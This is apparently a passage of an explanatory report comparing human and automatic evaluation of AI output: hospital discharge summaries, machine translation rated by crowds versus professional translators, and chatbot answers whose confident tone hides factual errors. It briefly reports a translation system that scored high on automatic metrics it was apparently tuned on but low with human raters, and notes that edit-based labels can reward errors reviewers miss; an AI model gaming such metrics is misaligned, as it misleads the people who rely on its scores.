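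One AI summary scored 4 or more overall, and no physician summary did. A sample of 100 is too small to compare such rare events. Even with no cases in 100, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would be 600 patients a year in a hospital with 20,000 discharges.

### Preference for shorter summaries

The AI summaries in San Francisco were more concise and less comprehensive than the physicians', whereas the Suki AI notes were more thorough and less succinct than the human ones. A general preference for longer or shorter documents cannot explain both results, because a preference for longer ones should have led the San Francisco reviewers to favour the physicians' summaries, and a preference for shorter ones should have led the Suki reviewers to favour the human notes.

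The San Francisco hospitalists, primary care doctors and nursing-facility doctors all rated the AI summaries as less comprehensive than the physicians'. They seem to have judged that easier reading roughly made up for this. The average of the three specific scores supports that explanation, at 3.96 for the AI and 3.95 for the physicians.

The doctors who receive summaries saw the largest gain in concision. Nursing-facility doctors gave the AI summaries 4.18 and the physicians' summaries 3.62, and primary care doctors gave them 3.51 and 3.07. These doctors know better than a hospitalist how much text they can use when a new patient arrives, so their ratings are good evidence about length. For judging what a summary should have contained, the hospitalists' error lists deserve more trust because the hospitalists searched the record. Half of the preference votes came from doctors whom the researchers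 had not asked to look for errors.

The blinding was probably imperfect here as well. The physician narratives contained more abbreviations and blanked-out identifying details, which could have helped reviewers guess the author.

### Editing effort as a preference signal

The edits that scribe vendors track can serve as a preference signal, since a draft that doctors barely change looks like one they approve of. Editing takes effort, so doctors are less likely to edit carelessly than to tick a box carelessly.

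Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, measured editing of summaries for 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. They compared the physicians' summaries with drafts from a tool by Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software and employs some of the paper's authors. Ten residents, doctors still in specialist training, edited both versions without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. They were told to make it complete, concise, cohesive and "confabulation-free", meaning free of hallucinations and other false statements.

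The main measure was the share of the text that residents changed, calculated as the fewest single-character changes needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. Residents changed less of the AI drafts (31.5%) than of the physician drafts (44.8%), but the edited AI drafts contained more errors. Eight attending physicians, who are fully qualified and supervise residents, compared the edited versions in pairs. They judged the version that began as a physician's draft to have fewer false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons and the version that began as an AI draft to have fewer in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129.

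Most of these errors were probably minor, since in 43 of the 52 comparisons the attendings rated the physician's version only slightly better. The attendings also rated the edited AI versions as more complete, and the combined scores for all four qualities did not differ significantly. But "slightly" describes only how the attendings compared the texts, since the researchers did not assess how harmful the remaining errors could be.

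The details of the edits give reason to doubt Small and colleagues' suggestion that less editing means the AI drafts were closer to the quality standard. The AI drafts averaged 282 words and the physician drafts 226, so the same number of changes would be a smaller share of an AI draft. Residents made an average of 617 character changes to the AI drafts and 782 to the physician drafts, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.63). Nearly all of the difference came from additions. Residents added an average of 359 characters to the physician drafts and 197 to the AI drafts, but deleted similar amounts from both.

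Those figures suggest residents spent more effort filling gaps in the physician drafts than correcting mistakes in either version. Some physician drafts may have been very short, since their length varied more than four times as much as the AI drafts' did. Adding a missing paragraph takes hundreds of characters, while changing the metformin dose in the earlier example from 1,000 mg to 500 mg takes three, or less than 0.2% of a draft of ordinary length. The percentage edited therefore gives little weight to the correction that could matter most to the patient.

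The researchers also used a language model trained on clinical notes to estimate how much editing changed the meaning of each draft. The estimated change was 2.4% for the AI drafts and 4.9% for the physician drafts. This is some evidence that the residents did more than tidy the wording of the physician drafts, but adding a paragraph about the patient's treatment could also change the meaning a lot without correcting anything false.

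### Automation bias

Even a measure that gave more weight to important corrections would depend on what the editor noticed. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output and overlook its mistakes. If a polished draft makes a doctor less watchful, the doctor finds fewer of its errors, including any dangerous ones, and so edits less.

Suppose one system's draft contains four errors, and a resident finds and corrects three. Another system's draft contains six, but it reads so well that the resident corrects only two. The second draft needed less editing but leaves four errors in the record, while the first leaves one. A vendor that chose the system whose drafts needed less editing would pick the wrong one. If it also used the edits as training labels, it would reward drafts whose errors doctors don't notice.

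Small and colleagues call their result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead rushed clinicians to make more documentation errors. Automation bias is one of several explanations they list. The attendings saw only the edited versions, so the AI drafts may have contained more errors before editing, and the residents may have been equally alert with both kinds of draft. The residents also didn't know which drafts came from the AI, although they may have recognized its style. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to count the errors in each draft before and after editing.

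Some of the errors arose because the models used in the study could not take in a whole hospital record, a limitation newer models no longer have. The tool instead summarized the notes, then summarized the summaries, and often got the order of events wrong. Ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may also not be enough to catch subtle errors, according to *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), a commentary on the New York study by two researchers from the San Francisco one. They accept that a realistic test needs some time limit, since doctors on a ward are short of time too.

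NYU Langone has since changed the tool so that every fact in an AI summary links to the note it came from, and the hospital plans a randomized trial of note quality and time spent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Small told the magazine that clinicians need to know AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". The links should make false statements easier to catch, if doctors follow them. They help less with omissions, the most common error in San Francisco, because an omitted fact has no link.

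On accuracy, the attendings' ratings deserve more trust than the editing data, because they can reflect errors that the residents missed.

### Equal scores and unequal trust in a Dutch hospital

An overall judgement can also reveal a problem that a total of structured scores hides. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested an Epic tool at the University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write Dutch summaries for 292 patients from 16 departments. Two clinicians from a pool of eight read each patient's AI and physician summaries without knowing which was which, and scored both from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness.

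The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the AI and physician summaries (p = 0.34). As in San Francisco, the AI summaries were less complete and more concise, averaging 124 words against the physicians' 204. The clinicians then answered yes or no to "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?" Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physician summaries but 85.3% of the AI ones. Both rejected nine AI summaries and no physician summaries. In individual answers, clinicians said no to AI summaries 52 times in 584 and to physician summaries 13 times.

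This question has no written criteria, so it is closer to a preference rating than to a structured quality score. The gap may arise because a high score for brevity can offset missing content in the total. A summary with 2 for completeness and 5 for everything else gets 12 out of 15, yet a doctor could reasonably refuse to rely on it. Twenty of the AI summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of these lacked the clinical course (what happened to the patient), and nine lacked the management plan. Twenty such summaries among 292 would barely change the median.

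Mehri and colleagues instead emphasize that clinicians may recognize the style of AI text and trust it less regardless of its quality. In an earlier study by their group, clinicians could identify most AI summaries but trusted them about as much as physician summaries. If the 20 least complete summaries are mostly the ones reviewers distrusted, missing content is the better explanation. If reviewers distrusted many summaries they had scored highly, style or suspicion of AI becomes more likely.

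The scores and trust answers are weak evidence of factual accuracy because the reviewers did not have the patients' full records. The reviewers reported no hallucinations, but they would have found it very hard to detect a plausible false statement. The median correctness score of 5 for both authors therefore shows only that the summaries looked correct. Mehri and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic, since a family doctor often receives a summary without the record. That makes it a reasonable test of whether readers would rely on a summary, but not of whether the summary is accurate enough to rely on.

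The trust answers should count for more than the equal totals in deciding whether the tool could work without a doctor's corrections. They may reflect some prejudice against AI, but a hospital can use them to find particular summaries to check against the record, which it can't do with tied totals.

### Emergency summaries that won on both measures

Preference and accuracy can favor the same summary. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) studied the "one-liner", a single sentence an emergency doctor uses to introduce a patient's background and complaint. Twenty-one emergency physicians compared AI and physician versions for 99 visits, with one reviewer for each visit. They preferred the AI's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, and rated 11 pairs as equal. The AI's sentences also scored higher for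 accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21).

Reviewers explained their choices in 55 of the cases, and many of the comments concern facts. One chose the AI's version because it "does not have invented PMH" (past medical history). Another rejected a sentence with the false claim that a patient was on oxygen. A single sentence contains only a few claims, and the reviewers saw both versions beside the relevant notes, so checking was easier than with a full discharge summary. This may be why accuracy influenced their choices more.

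However, the accuracy scores have their own bias. The AI wrote from selected notes on the patient's previous hospital stay, and the reviewers checked both sentences against the same notes. The emergency physicians had written theirs after talking to the patient. If a patient mentioned a new symptom or a drug they had stopped taking, the physician's sentence could be right but appear invented. The researchers removed 12 of the 111 completed reviews because the two sentences gave different reasons for the visit, but this could not remove every such case. They describe the AI's measured advantage as a likely upper limit.

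The preference result is also less certain than the scores. The AI won 56.8% of the comparisons that were not ties. The 95% confidence interval runs from 46.4% to 66.7%, which includes an even split. Agreement between the two measures is therefore less reassuring than it seems. The same reviewers also used the same incomplete notes for both, so missing information could have pushed both results towards the AI.

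### Whether review makes the drafts acceptable

Equal preference is useful evidence that doctors would accept the AI drafts, and it makes a common, obvious defect unlikely. It can't establish safety, because a preference vote counts each pair once, however bad the worse summary is. Suppose reviewers have no preference in 99 of 100 pairs, but in the other pair the AI summary leaves out a drug the patient needs to survive. Even if the reviewer notices and votes against it, the AI's win rate falls only from 50% to 49.5%, counting each tie as half a win.

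Williams and colleagues conclude that using the drafts after human review may be a viable option for hospitalists. In support, they point out that doctors rated the two kinds of summary about equally, that the average potential for harm was low, and that physicians' own summaries also contain errors. An imperfect draft can still be useful if the doctor who signs it can correct it.

As a rough estimate from these error counts, a doctor reviewing an AI draft would have to remove about 37% of its errors, without adding new ones, to bring it down from 2.91 errors to the physicians' 1.82. That seems achievable, and it would also make the total harm points roughly equal, because the average error was equally harmful in both. But a doctor who corrected every inaccuracy and hallucination and missed every omission would still leave 1.75 errors, almost as many as a physician's summary has, so the review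 has to include a search for missing information. The doctor who treated the patient is well placed to do this, but one who took over that morning may have to read the record again, which the draft was supposed to make unnecessary.

Other tests suggest that having doctors correct AI drafts can work well. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomized trial with simulated cases, found that AI-assisted clinicians wrote better discharge summaries on nearly every measure than clinicians working alone. The AI-assisted summaries averaged 7.8 out of 10 for overall quality. Unedited AI summaries scored lowest on most measures but were comparable to the unassisted clinicians' summaries on possible harm.

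Review can also remove useful details. In a South Korean study described in JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes with and without AI drafts. The AI-assisted notes scored higher than manual ones for correctness (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03). But the unedited drafts scored even higher for completeness (4.34), so the physicians may have cut details that the raters wanted to keep.

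These results support letting doctors use AI drafts if they have the time and knowledge to correct them, but they don't justify assuming that a signed summary has been checked. Subramanian and Rosner warn that doctors may become complacent about reviewing AI drafts as they get used to them, and call for hospitals to keep monitoring the tools after introducing them. A hospital could do this by regularly comparing a sample of signed summaries with the full records and counting the serious errors in each, including omissions.

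## Machine translation rated by crowds and by professional translators

Crowd raters and professional translators have scored the same machine translations on the same scale, so their scores can be used to test how much a rater's training matters. The hospital studies can't test this because their raters were clinicians. The translations come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has run competitions between translation systems since 2006 and recruits people to rate the entries.

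*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reexamined the news translations from the 2020 competition. It compared ten complete translations of 1,418 segments (each a sentence or more) from English to German, and ten of 2,000 segments from Chinese to English. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest. For one of the German translations, Human P, linguists reworded an existing human translation as much as possible, using synonyms and different sentence structures.

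| Evaluation | Raters | What they did | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020, English to German | 100 researchers and translators | Scored each segment from 0 to 100 against the English source | 0.47 |
| WMT 2020, Chinese to English | 115 crowd raters | Scored each segment from 0 to 100 against a human translation, without the Chinese source | 0.86 |
| Crowd scale | 276 crowd raters for German, 70 for English | Scored each segment from 0 to 6 against the source | 1 |
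| Professional scale | Six professional translators in each direction | Scored each segment from 0 to 6 against the source | 3 |
| MQM | Six other professionals in each direction | Marked each error and its severity | 3 |

On the 0–100 and 0–6 scales, raters gave an overall score to one translation at a time, whereas the votes behind chatbot rankings are choices between two responses. The scores are close to pure preference ratings, although the 0–6 scale came with short descriptions. On that scale, 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar, 4 meant most of the meaning survived with few grammar mistakes, and 0 meant nonsense.

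### How MQM turns errors into a score

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is an error annotation scheme developed in two European Union research projects. Raters see the source text alongside the translation and assign each error a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or awkward style. An error is major if it could mislead the reader, usually because it changes the meaning significantly, and minor if it is noticeable but not misleading. Raters can use a third label, "neutral", to record a personal preference without affecting the score.

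In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, a major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled for the rater to tell the errors apart is labeled a "non-translation" and scores 25. Raters mark at most the five worst errors in a segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

Suppose a German sentence means "The city will close the bridge on Tuesday so that engineers can inspect two of its pillars", and a system translates it as:

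> On Thursday , the city will close the bridge so that engineers can make an inspection of two of its pillars.

One rater marks the wrong day as a major mistranslation (5 points), "make an inspection of" as awkward (1 point), and the space before the comma as a minor punctuation error (0.1 points), for a total of 6.1. A second rater overlooks the space and gives 6. A third marks the space but considers the wordy phrase a matter of taste, and gives 5.1. The segment's score is the average of the three, about 5.7, and a system's score is the average over all its segments.

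Another system writes, "The city will close on Tuesday the bridge so that engineers can make inspection of two pillars of it." This version has three minor errors, so it scores 3. A reader without the source would probably prefer the first version. MQM ranks the clumsy but faithful version higher, unlike the PDQI-9 total, which failed to do this with the two metformin notes. Because raters mark at most five errors per segment, minor errors alone can never add up to a larger penalty than one major error.

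### How the rankings changed

The table shows all the human translations, along with the machine translations that did best and worst under MQM. Lower MQM scores are better.

| Translation | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human B | 1st | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) | 0.75 (1st) |
| Human A | 4th | 5.20 (2nd) | 4.90 (2nd) | 0.91 (2nd) |
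| Human P | 10th | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) | 1.41 (3rd) |
| Best machine | 3rd | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) | 2.02 (4th) |
| Worst machine | 8th | 4.85 (10th) | 3.32 (10th) | 2.99 (10th) |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human A | not ranked | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 9th of 9 | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| Best machine | 1st | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
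| Worst machine | 5th | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

Human P came last in the WMT ratings and third under MQM. In Chinese to English, Human B went from last to second.

The professionals who used the simple 0–6 scale also put every human translation above every machine translation. In German, their ranking of the ten translations differs from the MQM ranking only in the order of two adjacent translations. In English, the two rankings match except for one tie. Crowd raters used the same scale and saw the same sources but placed two machines above Human P and five above the Chinese-to-English Human B. In this case, the raters' expertise mattered more than the rating method.

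Crowd raters also saw less difference between good and bad translations. Their scores for the best and worst German translations were 0.46 points apart, while the professionals' scores were 1.84 apart. Professionals can see when a free translation is correct, but Freitag and colleagues think crowd raters favour literal ones, which are easy to check word by word. That would explain why the crowd marked down Human P, which linguists had deliberately reworded to be less literal.

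No crowd raters in the study marked errors under MQM, so it can't show whether written rules would have improved the crowd's judgement. The crowd also rated each segment only once, while the professionals rated it three times. That makes the crowd's close rankings less certain, but it doesn't explain why the crowd scored nearly everything so high.

### Problems with the WMT ratings

The most striking reversal, Human P's rise from last place, is weaker evidence about crowds than it looks, because the WMT raters for English to German were researchers and translators. A count from the published rankings suggests they did worse than the crowd. Of the 45 possible pairs of the ten translations, the WMT ranking reverses the MQM order in 16, and the crowd's 0–6 ranking reverses it in four.

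The likely reason is how WMT collected its ratings. After it removed untrustworthy raters, each system had fewer than half as many ratings as there were German segments, and the rated documents differed between systems. A translation could therefore rank lower because its raters happened to get harder documents, even if those raters were experts.

In Chinese to English, the WMT raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with another human translation, without seeing the source text. A correct translation that differed from the other one could therefore look wrong. Their ranking reverses the MQM order in 18 of 36 pairs, which is no better than chance. The crowd raters on the 0–6 scale saw the source and still reversed 18 of 45 pairs, so access to the source wasn't enough to make them reliable. Comparing crowd workers with professional translators on the 0–6 scale gives much better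 evidence for the value of expertise than either WMT ranking, because both groups could check the same material.

Even among professionals, the rating method matters more for single segments than for whole systems. The professionals' 0–6 scores and the MQM scores agreed almost perfectly on whole systems, but on individual segments their Kendall's tau was only about 0.5. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means the two methods order about one pair in four differently. A developer who only wants to know which system is best could use the cheaper 0–6 scale, but one who wants training labels would get noticeably different labels from the two methods.

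Freitag and colleagues also argue that MQM is needed to separate systems of similar quality. They cite two Chinese-to-English systems that were 0.04 points apart on the professionals' 0–6 scale but scored 5.19 and 5.48 under MQM. But MQM scores are more spread out in general. The gap is 9% of the distance between the best and worst translations on the 0–6 scale and 12% under MQM, so the gain is modest.

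### Automatic metrics as an alternative to raters

An automatic metric is a program that scores translations, usually by comparing them with a human translation. Simple metrics count matching words or characters, and newer ones use a trained language model to compare meanings. Freitag and colleagues found that almost all the metrics in the 2020 competition gave rankings of the machine systems that were closer to the MQM professionals' ranking than the WMT raters' ranking was. The metrics' average tau with MQM was 0.64 for German and 0.44 for English.

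These averages come from only a few systems, seven for German, and on average the correlations were not statistically significant by this measure. When the researchers added human translations to the ranking, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16. A metric could therefore rank machine translations better than poorly organized human raters could, but it couldn't reliably rank a better human translation above the machine translations.

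Metrics become less trustworthy once developers train systems to score well on them. In the 2025 competition, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that human raters placed it considerably lower overall, and suggest that this was because its developers had trained it using automatic metrics. Human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100 for English to Egyptian Arabic, although the metrics ranked it first. Systems in that category tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a mistake that metrics can miss if the target language isn't specified.

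Programs are also still poor at finding individual errors. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best automatic raters in the 2025 competition scored 9–13% at locating errors, while human annotators scored 47%. The measure, F1, combines the share of marked text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that the rater marked. The human score is also low, which means that professionals often disagree about where an error is.

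### Whether MQM deserves to be the standard

Freitag and colleagues call MQM their "platinum standard" and judge other ratings by how closely they match it, so a crowd rating that differs from MQM counts as wrong by definition. The MQM error weights are also open to question. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. The MQM guidelines recommend 10. A ranking could stay nearly the same across different samples of segments and still be wrong.

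However, recalculating from the published scores shows that the main result does not depend on the weights. In German, all three human translations have lower penalties than every machine for both major and minor errors, so no choice of weights could put a machine ahead. In Chinese to English, Human B has slightly more minor errors than any machine, but so few major ones that it would still rank above them all if a major error counted for only 1 point.

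A more serious possibility is that professional translators penalize things that readers don't mind, but about half of the machines' penalty was for mistranslations, and most readers of the news would mind being given the wrong facts. The machines' penalty for mistranslations was more than four times that of the two ordinary human translations. About 88% of the errors the professionals marked in German were minor, and a fifth of all errors concerned punctuation, but these added little to the penalty.

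The raters and the human translators also belong to the same profession and may share ideas about what makes a good translation, but the detailed scores don't look like favouritism. The MQM raters penalized human translators more than machines for adding material not in the source and, in Chinese to English, for omissions and spelling errors. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators sometimes sacrifice accuracy to make a text read well.

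MQM doesn't measure how much an error matters to a particular reader. The researchers left out the "critical" severity that many versions include, because its meaning depends on how people will use the translation. A wrong date for a concert and a wrong dose of a drug can therefore both receive a 5-point penalty. The professionals' ratings deserve more trust than the crowd's for deciding which system conveys the meaning of news articles most faithfully, but a hospital translating discharge instructions would need a severity scale based on harm.

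### Current practice at WMT

MQM is expensive because it needs raters who know its categories. WMT now mostly uses Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark minor and major errors without naming their type, then give each segment an overall score from 0 to 100. The ranking uses the overall scores. ESA raters therefore give something close to a preference rating, but only after looking for errors. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that ESA was 32% faster than MQM and that raters agreed with each other more. Scores calculated from the marked errors alone worked less well than the overall scores.

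In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Human translations were available for 15 of the 16 pairs and reached the top group in only six. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14. In English to Chinese, the human translation ranked 11th of 19, which looks very different from the 2020 results.

Kocmi and colleagues describe the raters as professional annotators, but their backgrounds varied. Grouping the results by type of rater, which the paper doesn't do, gives a pattern similar to the one from 2020:

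| Raters | Language pairs with a human translation | Human translation in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators, in some cases with other linguists | 6 | 5 |
| Linguists, researchers, students and other annotators at Charles University | 3 | 0 |
| Bilingual speakers from a paid "expert crowd" on the Toloka platform | 6 | 1 |

This is only suggestive, because the groups rated different languages. Professional translators rated Icelandic, where the best machine scored ten points below the human translation, and machines may be bad at Icelandic. The human translations also came from different agencies, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that they may contain errors. The organizers had deliberately chosen difficult texts. Still, the overall result of six out of 15 does not prove that professional translators can no longer tell machine translations from human ones.

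Even professional translators no longer reliably put the human translation first. In 2025, raters of English-to-Japanese translations gave the human translation 89.2 and Gemini 85.8. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) then asked another group of professional translators to score ten translations of texts from the same competition, excluding fiction. Gemini came first in three of the study's four set-ups and second in the other, while the human translation came between third and fifth. Different texts, instructions or raters could explain the change.

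The four set-ups differed in how many translations the raters saw at once. Raters took an average of 77.8 seconds per segment when they saw one translation at a time and 53.7 seconds when they saw three side by side. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation also fell, from 20 points to 17. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three at a time, partly because an error in one translation helps the rater spot the same error in another. However, raters marked fewer errors when they saw three, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may have come from less careful checking. Seeing three at a time also didn't make raters more consistent when they scored the same translation twice.

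A researcher with translation experience rechecked part of the 2025 Serbian data and found faults in the annotation. Raters had left some non-existent words unmarked, marked some correct passages as errors, and penalized several systems heavily and inconsistently for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The researcher then rated 40 documents again. The human translation had probably been underrated, but Gemini still clearly beat it. Better annotation therefore doesn't always restore the human lead, although this evidence is one person's judgement on a small sample.

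The same researcher also marked passages that were translated exceptionally well, which raters aren't asked to do under MQM or ESA. GemTrans had the most such passages, though it had come only eighth in the official ranking. Good idiomatic phrases made up 5.7% of its words, compared with 4.2% of the human translator's, but it also made many grammatical errors. The good phrases can't raise a score that is based on errors.

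This matters most for literature. Fiction received the highest average scores of any type of text in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that raters looking for errors may give high marks to a translation that has none but loses the author's voice. Readers may notice the loss. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) summarize their result in their study's title, *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations*. If a translation is meant to give pleasure, readers' preferences are direct evidence of whether it succeeds, and a low error count is not enough to overrule them.

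For its next conference, on 28 and 29 October 2026, WMT (2026) is using the side-by-side version of ESA. Its reference translations will be machine output that people have corrected or that a program has selected and reviewed. Comparing a machine's translations with these references can't show whether it translates better than a professional who translates from scratch.

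## Chatbot answers rated by crowds, experts and error checkers

A qualified rater can check all of a translation against its source text, but a chatbot's answer can make claims about anything, and the rater has to look up each one. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested what crowd raters' overall scores measure when they judge chatbot answers. The models they used are now several generations old, but later researchers have found similar habits in people who rate newer ones.

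Their prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to instructions. The 900 outputs came from four language models and from people who had written texts for the same tasks. To measure how much each type of error lowered the overall score, the researchers used a Lasso regression, which drops error types that add little to the prediction. The weight of each remaining type is the expected fall in the overall score when that error is present, and refusals had a much larger weight than factual errors. The regression dropped four of the ten types, but these were also the rarest, so the result doesn't show that raters would forgive, say, a harmful answer.

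Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). To test the error marks, the researchers included answers that the same model had written to a different prompt. Such answers are off topic, but their facts are as likely to be true as those in any other answer. Raters still marked them as having more factual errors and more contradictions. Untrained raters therefore seem to let a bad overall impression of an answer influence which errors they mark in it.

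Marking errors also influences the overall score. The people who marked errors gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. Asking raters to look for errors first, as the translation competitions now do, therefore changes what an overall score measures.

### How confident wording hides factual errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about style. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowd raters scored the 1,500 answers for quality, marked errors in them and rated their assertiveness. Because a change of style could also change how many errors an answer contained, the researchers checked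 300 examples for each error type themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misstatements of the prompt: crowd | Misstatements of the prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None about style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

*Share of answers with each type of error, excluding refusals.*

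The crowd found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowd found errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers, 21% in answers given no style instruction and 9% in assertive answers.

The crowd raters had little time to check facts. The researchers told them to use Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 per pair of answers. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The researchers also combined several raters' marks by majority, so an error that only one rater in four looked up did not count. That could explain part of the low error rates the crowd reported, but not why the gap widened when the answers sounded more confident.

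The researchers' own marks are not neutral either, because they knew what they were testing. Their percentages are also consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per style (for example, 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 12 in 59 with no style instruction), so the apparent rise in real errors could be due to chance. The crowd's rates are less affected by chance because they come from about 300 answers per style. Assertive answers were probably no more accurate than ordinary ones, yet the crowd marked half as many factual errors in them. The researchers' checks therefore deserve more trust than the crowd's on whether the answers were true.

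Assertiveness ratings and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that raters may perceive good answers as more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that raters reward a confident tone. The rating question makes that explanation more likely, because it appeared under the heading "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the answer was. Answers are persuasive partly because they are correct and complete.

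The style instructions also changed what the answers said. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. With the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. Someone who wanted sloe gin would prefer the recipe regardless of tone. To isolate the effect of confidence, researchers would have to keep an answer's claims the same and change only the wording around them.

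### Citations in search answers

A chatbot that searches the web can show where its claims come from, which should make them easier to check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from users who compared two anonymous search assistants on their own questions. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how each related to the votes. Longer answers and answers with more citations won more often.

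For about 800 conversations, a language model also read the cited pages and labelled each one as supporting the claim beside it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-unit advantage in either raises an even chance of winning to about 57%. The researchers normalized the differences between answers, so a unit is not a single citation. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

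Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. Their analysis is correlational, as they note, and the data also fit a milder explanation, that some users may have voted for broader coverage. An answer that covers more ground makes more claims and collects more citations of both kinds. But if many users had been opening the links, answers with irrelevant or contradicting citations should have received fewer votes, and there is no sign that they did. In some of the irrelevant cases, the claim differed only subtly from the cited page, so a user could discover the mismatch only by reading the page.

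Users can still vote for the answer with better facts. In another test, users of the ordinary chatbot arena compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, and the researchers hid the citations so they couldn't sway the votes. Users showed no significant preference over all 544 comparisons, but on factual look-ups they preferred the version that had searched (p = 0.012), which tended to give exact figures, dates and names. They may have known or checked that these details were right, or they may have liked how precise the answers looked.

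Three experts reviewed 100 of the Search Arena votes and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. That is better than the 50% expected from random voting, but it leaves a lot of disagreement. Users have an advantage over the experts because only the person who asked a question knows what it was for. Their votes are good evidence of which answer served them, but the labels deserve more trust on whether the citations support the claims. Although a language model produced the labels, it did so by comparing each claim with its source.

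A small fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) shows how much spotting errors depends on what the user already knows. In 50 conversations, the researchers identified 12 answers with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes. By contrast, a user who was an expert on Italian comics kept questioning the model until it produced a hallucination. The sample is too small to estimate how often users choose the less accurate answer.

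### Lay readers and inaccurate medical answers

The same problem is more serious when the question is medical, since a patient may act on the answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them too. (The medical journal *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

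In the main comparison, 96 members of the public each read ten questions and answers without knowing who had written them.

| Lay readers' rating | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

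The low-accuracy answers got slightly higher ratings than the doctors' answers on every measure, but only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. Readers were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors'.

The doctors' answers were a weak standard of comparison. They were short forum posts, some with spelling mistakes, and one repeated the patient's question before recommending a specialist. "Low accuracy" is also a loose label, since it covered answers where three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes".

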